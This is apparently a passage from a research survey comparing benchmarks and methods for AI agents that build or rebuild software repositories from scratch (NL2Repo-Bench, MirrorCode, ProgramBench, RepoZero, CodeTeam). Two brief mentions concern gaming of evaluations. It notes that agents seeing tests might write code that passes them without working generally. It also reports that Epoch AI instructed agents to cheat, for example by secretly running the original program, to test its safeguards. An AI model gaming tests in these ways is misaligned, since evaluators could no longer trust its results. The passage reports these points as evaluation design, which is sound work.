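The planning graph beat mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent, by 10 to 78 points in all six comparisons. This is the best evidence that the graph helps, because it comes from a rival team. However, the systems shared a code-writing process, so the comparisons provide little evidence of how an ordinary agent would do if it worked in its own way from start to finish. The experiment also did not equalise spending. The results also confirm that coverage is a weak measure. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Paper2Code covered 91% of the categories in requests but passed 4% of the tasks.

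Repo0, the team's own method, revises the plan before any coding starts. It keeps one graph of requirements and another of components, the parts of the program that will meet those requirements. A component's cohesion is the number of links among its requirements divided by the number of possible links. For example, a component with four requirements has six possible links, so if it has two links, its cohesion is 0.33. Repo0 splits a large enough component if its cohesion is below two thirds, and considers merging two components if they share more than 70% of their combined requirements. It stops when there are no more splits or merges to make.

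The benefit of these revisions is uncertain because the paper reports two different pass rates for GPT-5 mini on statsmodels without them, 73.5% and 81.9%. The revisions therefore added either 12 points or fewer than 4. Writing the components in dependency order made a larger difference on statsmodels. Without it, the pass rate fell by 30 points there, by 7 points on django, and not at all on requests, which is a much smaller project.

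### CodeTeam and the cost of a team

CodeTeam, the multi-agent system whose library results appeared earlier, imitates a software company. Four "architect" agents each draft a design, with different preferences so that the drafts vary. A "chief technical officer" agent discards invalid designs, scores the rest and turns the highest-scoring one into a contract that specifies the files, their interfaces and dependencies, and the agent responsible for each file. "Developer" agents write the files in dependency order. They see short summaries of the other files' interfaces instead of the full code. A "quality assurance" agent writes temporary tests and returns failures to the responsible developer, for up to three rounds.

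Wang and colleagues ran CodeTeam and six other methods, all with Qwen3.8-27B, on SketchEval and the NL2Repo-Bench library tasks. The last two columns give the median use per library attempt. A node-hour is one hour on one machine.

| Method | SketchEval score | Library tests passed | Model calls | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 42.9 | 33.3% | 1 | 0.8 |
| AutoGPT | 46.8 | 38.9% | 24 | 10.5 |
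| ChatDev | 47.6 | 39.5% | 16 | 7.2 |
| MetaGPT | 48.5 | 40.7% | 18 | 8.5 |
| CodeS | 50.0 | 43.3% | 14 | 7.0 |
| Coordinator and workers | 52.6 | 46.6% | 40 | 27.5 |
| CodeTeam | 53.9 | 48.2% | 44 | 30.0 |

AutoGPT is a single general-purpose agent that works in a loop, while MetaGPT and ChatDev are teams of agents organized like companies. CodeS beat all three with slightly less computing. These results support sketching better than the 2024 similarity scores do, because the tests ran the code.

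CodeTeam passed 5.0 percentage points more tests than CodeS (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 7.8), but used more than four times as many node-hours. Its 1.7-point lead over a simpler arrangement, in which a coordinator hands tasks to workers, could be due to chance. More than half of CodeTeam's lead over CodeS disappeared when Wang and colleagues raised the other methods' budgets to about 30 node-hours. With that budget, CodeS passed 46.1% of the tests and a single agent passed 45.8%. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for CodeTeam's remaining 2-point leads.

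In the ablations, a version of CodeTeam that could also look up designs from other repositories passed 55.0% of the tests on 24 library tasks. Removing the testing and repair loop lowered the pass rate by 7.2 points, the only statistically significant drop after correction for multiple comparisons. Replacing the contract with a direct plan lowered it by 5.3 points, just short of significance. Using one architect instead of four lowered it by 1.2 points, accepting the first valid design without ranking lowered it by 0.6, and fixing the number of developers at four had almost no effect. The benefit seems to come mainly from running tests and agreeing on interfaces, which a single agent can also do.

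### Stronger models and ordinary coding agents

Direct generation has improved since 2024, which leaves less room for a plan to improve the results. On SketchEval, sketching scored 32 points higher than direct generation with CodeLlama-34B and 7 points higher with Qwen3.8-27B. Different teams ran the two experiments, so the comparison is rough. Even the 7-point lead may be exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues limited each call to 8,192 tokens and direct generation had to write the whole project in one call.

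As of December 2026, there appears to be no controlled test of ZeroRepo or CodeTeam with a current frontier model. *RepoZero* (2026) notes that few agents specialise in building repositories from scratch, and says a major reason is that the results are hard to check automatically. Agent teams have built programs as large as compilers, but the evidence comes from case reports that don't compare the team with a matched single agent. On NL2Repo-Bench, three general-purpose scaffolds scored about the same.

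Ordinary coding agents can now complete some repositories without a specialised planning system. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave commercial-style production agents a requirements document, a list of interfaces and an empty workspace, and counted a task as solved only if every hidden test passed. No agent configuration solved every task, but together they solved all but one. CodeTeam solved none of its tasks by the same standard, though it used a smaller model and different projects. To show that specialised planning helps, a planner would now have to beat agents like these on the same tasks, with the same model and budget.

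## Building a Python library from a requirements document

The library tasks that CodeTeam never fully solved come from *NL2Repo-Bench*, which researchers at ByteDance, several Chinese universities and other groups published in December 2025. An agent receives one long document and an empty workspace, and must build an installable Python library that passes the original library's tests. The first scores were low, and the researchers used them to explain why agents fail at long projects. They based some of their explanations on experiments and others on comparisons between a handful of models.

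### From a finished library to a task

The team chose 104 open-source libraries with 300 to 120,000 lines of code. Each had at least ten GitHub stars, a rough sign that other people use it, and a working test suite for pytest, a common Python testing tool. The largest groups are system tools (24 libraries) and data processing (18). The team sorted the libraries into difficulty levels by length, with 26 easy (up to 1,500 lines), 46 medium (up to 4,000), and 32 hard (over 4,000).

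Annotators then wrote a requirements document for each library from its existing code, averaging 18,800 tokens per document. A program first listed every class, function and constant in the code, along with its signature and location. The annotators described the purpose, inputs, return values and behaviour of each one. They could use a language model for the first draft but had to check every detail against the source code. They also added an overview of the project, a list of the packages it needs, its directory structure, and usage examples for some important functions.

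Python experts reviewed the documents, and a program checked that no core function was missing. The team also ran strong agents on the tasks, and a senior engineer examined the failed tests to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. The engineer corrected the document or the test environment where necessary, aiming to leave only failures caused by the model.

In the main experiment, the agent received one instruction and could work for an unlimited number of rounds, with no further replies from a person. The team then ran the original tests on the agent's code in a separate container. Wang and colleagues, who used the same tasks for CodeTeam, counted between 10 and 80 tests per library, with a median of 24.5, so one test typically accounts for about four percentage points of a library's score.

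The agents also had internet access. OpenHands, which ran most of the models, includes a browser and a tool for fetching web pages, and the original libraries are public. The team does not report whether any agent looked up the original code. Later experimenters disabled internet access to prevent this.

### What the document leaves to design

The researchers contrast their benchmark with Commit0, where agents start from files that already contain the function signatures. They describe their own tasks as having "no scaffolding or signatures". The workspace contains no code, but the requirements document does include signatures. The researchers instructed annotators to include the complete directory layout (apart from the tests), the required packages with version numbers, the signature of every class and function, and import examples. An agent could recreate much of Commit0's starting point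 by copying this information into files.

Chen and colleagues, who developed the Repo0 planning method, therefore say that the benchmark skips the design stage. They write that it provides a "golden repository architecture", meaning one known to be correct.

For a to-do library, such a document might list a storage file, a `TaskStore` class in it, and an `add` method that takes a title and a due date and returns a task ID. The agent would still have to decide whether to keep the tasks in a list or a database, how to generate the IDs, and how `add` and a separate `delete` method share the same data. It would also have to write the code inside every function, decide what to build first, and find its own mistakes. But it would not have to decide whether the library needs a storage file or which classes and methods in that file the other files can use.

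In principle, the agent also designs the packaging, the configuration files that tell Python how to install the library. But Yang and colleagues point out that the benchmark restores the original packaging files before running the tests, so mistakes in the agent's versions may not affect its score.

Hidden tests make this level of detail hard to avoid. But, as on RealBench, the scores then reflect how well an agent implements a design, not whether it could create one. The early failures are also more striking because the models were given most of the architecture.

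### The first results

These were the scores in December 2025. The difficulty columns give test pass rates, and the last column shows how many of the 104 libraries were fully solved in a single run.

| Model and scaffold | Test pass rate | Easy | Medium | Hard | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 40.2% | 51.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 39.9% | 55.3% | 43.0% | 21.4% | 3 |
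| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cursor | 39.2% | 52.9% | 41.4% | 24.8% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 37.0% | 53.1% | 41.3% | 16.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Cursor | 34.2% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 16.8% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenHands | 27.6% | 43.1% | 29.1% | 12.9% | 1 |
| Kimi K2, OpenHands | 22.7% | 40.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenHands | 22.2% | 35.7% | 21.6% | 12.1% | 1 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 21.7% | 38.4% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 1 |
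| Qwen3-Instruct, OpenHands | 17.9% | 34.7% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 1 |
| GLM-4.6, OpenHands | 17.5% | 34.4% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 2 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, OpenHands | 13.8% | 25.0% | 11.3% | 6.5% | 1 |

No model fully solved more than five libraries. Scores have since risen considerably. In a rerun published in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, fully solved 22.1% of the libraries.

Every model did worse on medium libraries than on easy ones, and worse again on hard ones. The drop probably reflects more than size, because scores also varied with the library's subject. No model passed more than 20% of the tests for the seven machine-learning libraries, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 59.8% on the utility libraries. The team suggests that complex algorithms are harder to reproduce than system tools with a clear structure.

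Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same in three scaffolds: OpenHands, Claude Code and the commercial coding agent Cursor. The nine models that ran in OpenHands ranged from 13.8% to 39.9%. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of scaffold. That is reasonable for general-purpose coding agents of that period, although the comparison between scaffolds used only one model. Despite the similar averages, there were some large differences between scaffolds. On the ten web-development libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 56.9% of the tests in Claude Code and 37.3% in OpenHands. With so few libraries and one run of each, that gap could be due to chance.

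How the work is organised can affect the score. In the CodeTeam experiment, the best method scored about 15 points higher than direct generation on the same libraries. But OpenHands, Claude Code and Cursor all let the model edit files and run commands repeatedly, and once a scaffold provides this loop, other differences between scaffolds may matter less.

### Stopping early and waiting for a reply

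Some agents scored badly because they stopped before the library was complete. An OpenHands agent ends its work by calling a tool named "finish". The team recorded an early stop when an agent called this tool in fewer than 100 turns (steps of the agent's loop). The team recorded a "non-finish" when the agent never called it, either because the agent halted to wait for a user or ran out of time.

GPT-5 did not call "finish" in 84.5% of tasks and stopped early in another 13.4%. It often set up part of the library and then waited for confirmation to continue. Nobody replied, so the tests were run on whatever code existed at that point. Its score of 21.7% therefore reflects a setup where it could not get an answer. A scaffold that automatically told it to continue might have raised the score, but the researchers did not test one.

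Qwen3-Thinking, a version of Qwen3 trained to write out long reasoning before it acts, called "finish" early in 49.0% of tasks and never called it in 46.2%. The researchers hypothesize that it stopped early because it checked the code in its reasoning instead of running it. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early and failed to finish in only 1.9% of tasks.

The 100-turn limit is a crude way to identify early stopping, because a capable agent may complete a small library in fewer turns. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) reran NL2Repo-Bench in *E2E-SWE* with 13 newer models and no internet access. GPT-5.5 averaged 34 turns and fully solved 12.5% of the libraries, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 53 turns and fully solved 19.2%. In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had averaged 182 turns in OpenHands and fully solved 2.9%. The two experiments used different scaffolds, so their turn counts are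 not exactly comparable, but a short run is clearly not a failure in itself.

The original data also show that long runs don't guarantee success. Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns, more than any other model, but passed 22.7% of the tests.

### Testing while writing, and broken imports

The researchers found three patterns in the order of the agents' actions. Stronger models tended to alternate between editing a file and running tests, so they saw the effect of each change immediately. Weaker models often went back and forth between listing folders and reading files without changing anything. Some made many edits in a row without running the code, and the errors accumulated until they were hard to untangle.

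They do not report how often each pattern occurred, but their counts of tool use suggest the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the file editor 1.3 times for every command it ran. The three lowest-scoring models, Qwen3-Instruct, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Thinking, used it between 1.9 and 2.3 times per command. This ratio is only a rough measure of testing, since agents also run commands to list files and install packages, and can open a file in the editor without changing it.

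The CodeTeam ablations are better evidence that testing helps, because they changed the method but kept the same model. But an agent's own tests are an imperfect guide to when it should stop. In 520 CodeTeam attempts, repositories the testing agent accepted passed an average of 55.2% of the original tests, compared with 40.0% for those it rejected.

NL2Repo-Bench found that import errors accounted for a significant portion of the failed tests. A library might lack `__init__.py`, a file that marks a folder as a Python package, or one module might try to import another from the wrong location. A test file usually begins by importing what it needs, and if that import fails, none of the tests in the file can run, even if most of the functions they call are correct. NL2Repo-Bench therefore changed its test procedure so that an error in loading one file did not prevent the tests in other files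 from running.

Another common problem was a mismatch between the library and its tests, such as a function with the wrong inputs or a class without an expected attribute. The researchers attribute this to agents missing subtle constraints, but unclear constraints in the document could also cause it, and a failed test looks the same in both cases.

### Planning tools and context windows

OpenHands also gives agents a task tracker, a to-do list that they can read and update. Across the nine models in OpenHands, the team found a correlation of 0.711 between how often a model used the tracker and how well it scored. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line with tracker use, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The researchers take the result as a sign that planning is central to building large repositories.

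Nine models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.711 runs from about 0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be close to zero or very strong. The team also calculated correlations for seven other tools, which makes it more likely that at least one would be high by chance.

Much of the correlation comes from Qwen3-Thinking, which never used the tracker and had the lowest score. Without that model, the published counts give a correlation of about 0.63, which is not statistically significant for eight models. The value also depends on the score used for DeepSeek-V3.2, which the paper lists as 27.6% in the main results and 22.2% in its table of turns.

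Even a reliable correlation would not show that the tracker improves the code. A model that works longer has more chances to use every tool, and better models may keep lists more often. GPT-5 used the tracker for 14.5% of its tool calls, the largest share of any model, but still scored 21.7%. The researchers did not test the tracker's effect directly by running the same model with and without it. Planning may well help, but the CodeTeam ablations provide stronger evidence that testing does.

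The argument about context windows has a similar weakness. The researchers argue that a larger window helps an agent keep its files consistent over a long session. They report that the three highest-scoring models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, can take in about a million tokens, compared with 128,000 to 256,000 for most of the others. But these three models come from only two developers, Anthropic and Google, and also differ from the rest in their training and much else.

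The paper's estimates also suggest that a typical run doesn't need such a large window. The document takes up about 18,800 tokens, the generated code between 10,000 and 50,000, and the conversation history about 90,000. The total of 119,000 to 159,000 tokens fits comfortably into a window of 256,000. A larger window might still help with unusually long runs, or with models limited to 128,000 tokens. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a smaller window would have tested whether window size matters.

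The researchers acknowledge that a large context window is not enough. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a 128,000-token window, scored higher than Kimi K2 and GPT-5, which had larger ones.

### Limiting the rounds

The team ran two experiments that changed one condition and kept the model the same, so they are better evidence of cause than the comparisons between models. The first limited the number of rounds Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use. The score rose steadily at every level of difficulty as the limit went from 50 to 200 rounds, but higher limits added very little.

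The researchers conclude that the main obstacles are reasoning, planning and consistency between files, rather than the number of steps. The first half of the result supports a simpler point, that agents pass fewer tests when they are cut off early. The levelling off is harder to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 182 turns without a limit, so most of its runs would have ended before or soon after the 200th turn. A higher limit allows such an agent to continue but doesn't make it do so. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the agent kept checking its work against the document for another 200 turns.

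### Revealing the tests

In the second experiment, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the original tests along with the document. The model ran in Claude Code both times.

| Libraries | Pass rate, document only | Pass rate, document and tests | Fully solved, document only | Fully solved, document and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 51.8% | 73.2% | 1 | 9 |
| Medium | 44.5% | 67.5% | 1 | 7 |
| Hard | 25.1% | 35.6% | 1 | 2 |
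| All | 40.2% | 59.4% | 3 | 18 |

The tests raised the average pass rate by 19 percentage points and the number of fully solved libraries from 3 to 18. They may have supplied information missing from the document. For example, if the document for the to-do library says that `add` rejects an empty title, a test might show which type of error it must raise. The tests may also have provided feedback, since an agent that misread a clear sentence in the document would see a test fail and could correct its code. An agent that can see the tests might also write code that passes them but doesn't work more generally.

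The experiment combines these effects. Researchers could separate them by adding the missing details to the document without showing the tests, or by letting the agent see which tests fail without letting it read them. The 19 points are best treated as a rough upper limit on how much missing information lowered this model's score, assuming it made good use of the tests.

The agent could read exactly what each test required, yet 41% of the tests still failed on average, and 64% failed for hard libraries. Missing information therefore cannot explain most of these failures, and the original libraries passed all the tests in the same environment. The failures are better evidence of limited skill, or of stopping too soon, than the scores from the main experiment are.

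The fully solved rate is much more sensitive to gaps in the document than the average pass rate is. Suppose a library has 24 tests, each with an independent 5% chance of depending on a detail the document omits. An agent that implements everything else perfectly would pass about 95% of the tests on average. But without lucky guesses, it would fully solve only about 29% of such libraries, because the chance that none of the 24 tests depends on a missing detail is 0.95²⁴.

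### Are some of the libraries unsolvable?

Ding and colleagues at Meta think many NL2Repo-Bench tasks may be impossible to solve fully from the document, because the requirements are incomplete or the tests are too strict. They base this on running the same 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench and on their own benchmark, E2E-SWE, which has 186 from-scratch tasks in 11 programming languages. The E2E-SWE tests are newly written and check only behaviour that is stated in the requirements or standard in the field.

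Every model fully solved a larger share of tasks on E2E-SWE than on NL2Repo-Bench. Claude Opus 5 solved 67.7% on E2E-SWE and 22.1% on NL2Repo-Bench, where 11 of the 13 models solved between 8 and 15 of the 104 libraries. The lower scores do not seem to be due to larger projects. The median original project has between 1,500 and 4,000 lines of code in NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 7,360 in E2E-SWE, and the models also wrote less text per task on NL2Repo-Bench.

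The models also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol came third on E2E-SWE, with 61.2%, but had the lowest score on NL2Repo-Bench, with 7.7%. If the NL2Repo-Bench tasks were just harder versions of the same work, a strong model would probably still outscore weaker ones. But differences of a few libraries could be chance, because each model attempted each NL2Repo-Bench task only once.

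Ding and colleagues did not inspect the NL2Repo-Bench tasks one by one, so their explanation is an inference, and they have an interest in showing that their own benchmark is better. They cite an audit that provides a precedent for such faults. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models kept failing and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of about three fifths of them. The libraries in NL2Repo-Bench also come with tests written to maintain one particular codebase, which can check internal details that another correct version would not share.

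If the explanation is right, the fully solved rates on NL2Repo-Bench underestimate what current models can do with clear requirements. It would explain less of the low scores from December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 60% of the tests on average, far more than a few omitted details per library would cause, and it still failed 41% when it could read the tests.

Stronger agents can fail because of a few details. Of the 121 failed submissions that Yang and colleagues graded on their Zero2Repo benchmark, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. The test pass rate gives credit for these near misses, but Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *NL2Repo-Pro* that it can overstate how much of a library works. Their benchmark, which shares some researchers with NL2Repo-Bench, contains 150 libraries with a median of 74,000 lines. The agent has no internet access and receives a separate specification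 for each feature, along with an overview of the dependencies between features.

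## Rebuilding an existing program without seeing its source code

A requirements document can leave out details that the hidden tests check, which may be one reason so few agents fully solve a library on NL2Repo-Bench. Three benchmarks from 2026, MirrorCode, ProgramBench and RepoZero, reduce this problem by having the agent reproduce existing, working software. In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program any number of times but can't read its source code.

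Suppose the manual of a to-do program says that a task needs a title, but not what happens if the user leaves it empty. The agent can run the original program with an empty title, see the exact error message and write code that prints the same one. It can check any other behaviour the same way, so the original serves as an exact specification. Programmers call such a source of correct answers an oracle.

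The original program also makes grading easier, because researchers can compare its output with the rebuilt program's without specifying function names or a file layout. The agent therefore has to make the design decisions that agents in NL2Repo-Bench get from the documents.

An agent with an oracle learns only about the inputs it tries, and the method suits only programs that always give the same output for the same input. *RepoZero* ran each test case 20 times and discarded those whose output varied, for example because it included the current time or a memory address.

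### How a MirrorCode attempt works

MirrorCode was developed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and METR, which evaluates AI models and is known for measuring how long a task they can complete. METR funded the work (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). The developers published preliminary results in April 2026 and the full benchmark in June. The benchmark has 25 command-line programs, which people use by typing commands, ranging from small Unix utilities to bioinformatics tools and interpreters for programming languages.

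Epoch AI describes an attempt in these steps:

1. **Starting material.** The agent receives the original program in a form it can run but not read, the documentation and some example tests. The task sets the programming language. The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download packages.
2. **Exploring and writing.** The agent runs the original with any inputs it chooses, observes the output, and designs and writes its own version.
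3. **Checking.** A tool scores the code on the visible tests whenever the agent asks, without ending the attempt. If the session outgrows the model's context window, the scaffold condenses the earlier part so that work can continue.
4. **Grading.** The graders copy the code into a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, so a program that secretly runs the original would fail. They then run all the tests, including the hidden ones, which make up 34% of the total on average.

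Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which come from the original project's test suite, real-world data and inputs written with the help of a language model. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including any error messages. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test.

To test these safeguards, Epoch AI explicitly told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded against the current version of the scaffold.

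### First results and a change of rules

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in June 2026, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers, but none solved any program in the largest size group. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

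Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses different rules from the paper that introduced the benchmark:

| | Paper, June 2026 | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages | Six for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

On the leaderboard, each of the 30 combinations of program and language gets three attempts, and the score is the average solve rate over the 15 programs. Leaving out the small programs, which all the models could rebuild, lowers the scores, but the larger token budget probably raises them. The net effect is hard to predict, and Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

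Secondary reports in August 2026 gave Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, a score of 64%, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the 64% is a leaderboard score, the improvement is probably larger than eight points, because the newer model earned no credit for easy programs. But it also had more tokens to work with. One program is worth 6.7 points on the leaderboard, so a small gap between two models may be due to a single program.

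### The gotree case

MirrorCode's best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reimplemented it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 working hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times as long as the model took. The range is wide because it is the developers' estimate of how long the job would take. The estimate is also for an engineer working without AI, which is increasingly uncommon.

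Gotree, the project most often cited as evidence of what models can build, was not solved under MirrorCode's rule and so does not add to the solve rate. According to a footnote on Epoch AI's page, the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only a rare case in a little-used command that edits date annotations. Clark (2026) nevertheless describes the task as solved in *Import AI 466*.

A test pass rate of 99.95% describes this program's usefulness better than a score of zero, since most users would never run into the fault. The strict rule is still reasonable for the whole benchmark. Failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests, so an average pass rate would make very different programs look almost equally good. It would also not show whether a model can finish a project, including the rare cases that take the most care.

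### ProgramBench: more programs and no visible tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) applies the same idea to 200 open-source programs, including the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. As in MirrorCode, the agent gets the documentation and a program it can run but not read, and has no internet access. It may write in any programming language.

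The main difference is that the agent sees none of the tests. It also has at most six hours and 1,000 steps. The researchers used mini-SWE-agent so that the scores would depend mostly on the model.

Another agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the tests. It had access to the original program, its source code, and its existing tests. It tried inputs, turned the results into tests, measured which lines of the source code the tests executed, and added tests to reach the rest. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that only confirm the program exits normally, and the agent rewrote them. The researchers then removed any test that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

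None of the nine models in the first experiment, published in May 2026, fully solved any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for 3.0% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 for 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 1.6%. The other six models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did not reach 95% on any program. All the models did better on simpler tools, such as the file manager nnn, than on large systems like FFmpeg.

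On the *ProgramBench* leaderboard of 11 May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the first model to fully solve any of the 200 programs. It solved one (0.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests for 13.5% of them. GPT-5.4 had scored zero on both measures a few days earlier, but the two runs also used different settings. GPT-5.5 used its "xhigh" setting, which allows much more reasoning, while GPT-5.4 used its default settings and stopped after an average of 16 calls.

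### RepoZero: parts of a library in another language

RepoZero, from researchers at Peking University, Baidu and elsewhere, has 600 tasks. In 400, the agent has to reproduce Python software in JavaScript, and in the other 200, C or C++ software in Rust. The researchers describe the task as reimplementing an entire repository from its interface specifications, but the prompts in the paper's appendix show a smaller task.

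The agent receives the source code of a short script that calls functions from a library, but not the source code of the library itself. For example, a script might use a few functions from mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. The agent must write a JavaScript version of the script and the parts of mpmath it needs, without outside packages. A language model wrote the scripts, and each makes 1 to 20 calls to the library, so an agent can succeed without rebuilding most of the library.

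The prompt also contains four example tests with their correct outputs. For the C++ tasks, it points to a compiled version of the original that the agent can run with any input, but the Python prompt doesn't mention one. About 40 test cases per script remain after filtering, and a task counts as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's in all of them.

Running in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, solving 54.7% of the JavaScript tasks and 47.6% of the Rust tasks. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 solved about 20% of each. About 40% of the programs that ran produced different output from the original. Some agents failed even the examples in their prompt, which the researchers attribute to the models losing track of earlier instructions in long sessions.

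The choice of scaffold had a larger effect here than on NL2Repo-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same in three scaffolds. GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved 45.5% of the JavaScript tasks in mini-SWE-agent but 27.5% in a version of OpenHands that offers only a command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores differed by about three points. A model that manages long sessions well may depend less on its scaffold, but two models are too few to establish this.

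### Why the scores can't be ranked together

All three benchmarks require a model to reproduce a program's behaviour exactly, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every test. Even so, their best scores at release range from 0% to 56%.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench | RepoZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent rebuilds | 25 whole programs | 200 whole programs | The library functions behind 600 scripts |
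| Can it run the original? | Yes | Yes | Yes for C++ tasks |
| Tests it can see | About two thirds | None | Four examples |
| Language | Set by the task | Free choice | Set by the task |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | No cap on steps |
| Best score at release | 56% | 0% | 54.7% (JavaScript), 47.6% (Rust) |

RepoZero's tasks are much smaller than those in MirrorCode and ProgramBench, so its scores don't show how often models can rebuild whole programs. The MirrorCode and ProgramBench results are harder to reconcile because their tasks look so similar. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly in MirrorCode, but it passed at least 95% of the tests for only six of ProgramBench's 200 programs, even though more than half of the 200 are smaller than gotree.

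The visible tests are probably a large part of the explanation. A MirrorCode agent can check its code against about two thirds of the tests, and each failure reveals a difference from the original. It can also use the visible tests to infer what kinds of input the hidden ones are likely to contain. A ProgramBench agent has to come up with its own inputs and can't tell whether its program would pass 60% of the tests or 99%.

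The agents also did very different amounts of work. An average ProgramBench attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 took 93 model calls and cost $3.81, while the gotree run cost 66 times as much. That run lasted 14 hours, so ProgramBench's time limit would have stopped it less than halfway through.

ProgramBench also has many tests per program, with a median of 770. At that number, a program that passes 99% of its tests still fails about eight and counts as unsolved. The looser 95% mark allows only 38 failures.

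### What a larger budget changes

Many coding benchmarks cap spending on each attempt at between $1 and $10, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). MirrorCode's developers wanted to give models a large enough budget to make a serious attempt, and one run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have stopped that run before it finished.

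In the preliminary results from April, Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree. *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026) relays Epoch AI's report that, on harder programs, the models were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. Epoch AI thought a larger token budget might plausibly let Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce Pkl, a configuration language and the hardest target discussed in its post. Steady progress up to the cut-off is a good reason to think the limit lowered the score, but it doesn't show that the model would eventually have passed every test, since the last few failures are often the hardest to fix. In June, no model solved any of the large programs, even with runs as long as 19 days.

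ProgramBench argues that its limits did not hold the models back. Agents submitted their programs voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 attempts, and most of the attempts that ran out of time came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so raising the six-hour limit alone would have changed few results. But an agent may submit an unfinished program because it doesn't know what is missing. GPT-5.4, for example, used a median of 17 commands per program, wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its attempts never changed a file after creating it. Its score therefore reflects its early stopping as well as its programming ability.

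The model that costs more to run does not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per ProgramBench program, seven times as much as Claude Opus 4.7, and did slightly worse. On MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as the older Claude Opus 4.1 for the same tasks, while GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5. Researchers have to keep the model the same to isolate the effect of the budget.

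In one RepoZero experiment, after DeepSeek-V3.1 had written its JavaScript program, a testing agent chose five new inputs and ran both the original program and the new one on them, treating the original's outputs as correct. If any outputs differed, the coding agent received the error and could revise its program.

| Scaffold | No revision | Up to one revision | Up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
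| OpenHands | 26.1% | 36.2% | 42.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 43.8% | 45.7% | 52.1% |

Two rounds of revision added 17 points in OpenHands and 8 in mini-SWE-agent. The model also received new information in these rounds, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra work alone. The researchers present the result as evidence for self-verification, but the correct answers came from the original program, which is a much more reliable guide than a model's own expectations. A team building something new wouldn't have those answers to check against.

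### Could the models have memorised the programs?

All three benchmarks use open-source software, so an agent might write gotree, for example, partly from memory.

MirrorCode's developers screened their programs for signs that the models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild others that did. If memory were the main reason for success, the opposite pattern would be more likely. The comparison is not decisive, because the memorised programs may also have been harder. Famous programs tend to appear often in training data, and many are large. A model could also have learned how a program works without being able to reproduce its code, and a screen for memorised text might miss that. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them, and expects the models' abilities to carry over to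 unfamiliar code. It also keeps three of the 25 programs private so that AI developers can't train models on them.

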